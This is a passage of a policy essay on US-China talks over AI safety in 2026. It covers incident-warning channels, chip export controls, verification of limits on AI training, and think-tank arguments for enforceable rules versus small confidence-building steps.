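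A government may keep quiet about its own accidents, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl. Private ownership could make disclosure more likely. Hugging Face, a separate company, disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered its own part in it. But a company that expects lawsuits and bad publicity has reasons to delay a report, especially if it thinks the report will reach Beijing. Reporting rules could reduce this fear by keeping reports confidential and limiting penalties for companies that report promptly.

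The problem of secrecy may be harder to solve. If an agent had broken in through a previously unknown software flaw, a useful warning would reveal the flaw, and perhaps how good the company's unreleased model was at finding such flaws. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Warnings raise the same problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms inspections, because information that reassures a rival may also help it.

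### How rivalry limits the agreements

Trump has supported talks with China only as far as they do not threaten the American lead in AI. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November he said "Whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

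On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the best that Chinese customers can buy with a licence. Bessent said the Chinese were ordering few H200s while they built up their own chip industry.

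Restrictions like these make some promises easier to check and others harder. Enforcing the rule on rented computing power requires identifying the customers, and inspectors verifying a cap on training would want the same information. But the rule applies to Chinese users of restricted chips, so Beijing learns nothing from it about American companies. Trump said that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". If the restrictions do push China to make more chips at home, foreign inspectors will depend more on the Chinese government to count them.

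China has not offered to slow down either. Its foreign ministry said in May that the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen covered communication, safety risks and human control but not the pace of development. China is behind, and the United States is restricting its access to chips, so it has an obvious reason to suspect that a common slowdown would keep it behind.

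Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's report that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a laggard that is close behind may prefer to race. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries can currently support.

### Enforceable rules or small steps

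Chatham House, a London think tank, gave a more general explanation in an analysis written before the September agreements. It argued that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It concluded that enforceable agreements were politically untenable for both countries.

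The American half of this argument seems incomplete, because domestic regulation doesn't restrain Chinese laboratories, and restraining them is the main thing a treaty could offer Washington. The Chinese half depends on inspectors needing to see the models, and verification methods now in development are meant to make that unnecessary. Those methods aren't ready, so China's objection is reasonable for now.

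Chatham House also blames the imbalance between companies and governments. Companies make the important decisions out of public view and have commercial reasons to resist limits or inspections. Regulators lack the computers, the staff and often the legal authority to examine a model themselves. When Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. If a government relies on what its companies tell it, it will struggle to assure a rival that they are keeping to an agreement.

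The June order to Anthropic shows that governments may have more power than this criticism suggests, at least to stop sales. The criticism applies better to what governments know. Chatham House expects durable rules to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. The early notification convention fits this pattern because it came five months after Chernobyl, but it only required states to report accidents and let them keep building reactors.

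Others think the two governments should begin with small steps. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical problems and leaving red lines and limits on releases until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. It also recommends keeping export controls out of the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest way to start is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Xiao also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

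Attending a meeting does little to build trust, because a government that meant to cheat would attend too. A government would build more trust by giving an early and accurate warning about an embarrassing accident at one of its leading companies, because it would be giving up some secrecy and prestige. The warning would also show that the government knew what the company was doing and was willing to admit it. A rival would want evidence of both before trusting a limit on AI training.

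Modest agreements could take the place of stronger ones, because leaders can announce a dialogue after every summit and still avoid the question of what their companies may build. But the United States and China had no official talks on AI for two years, and it's hard to see how they could have reached a stronger agreement without talking.

Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If the two leaders publish a definition of the incidents each side must report, both governments will have to decide what to require of their companies.
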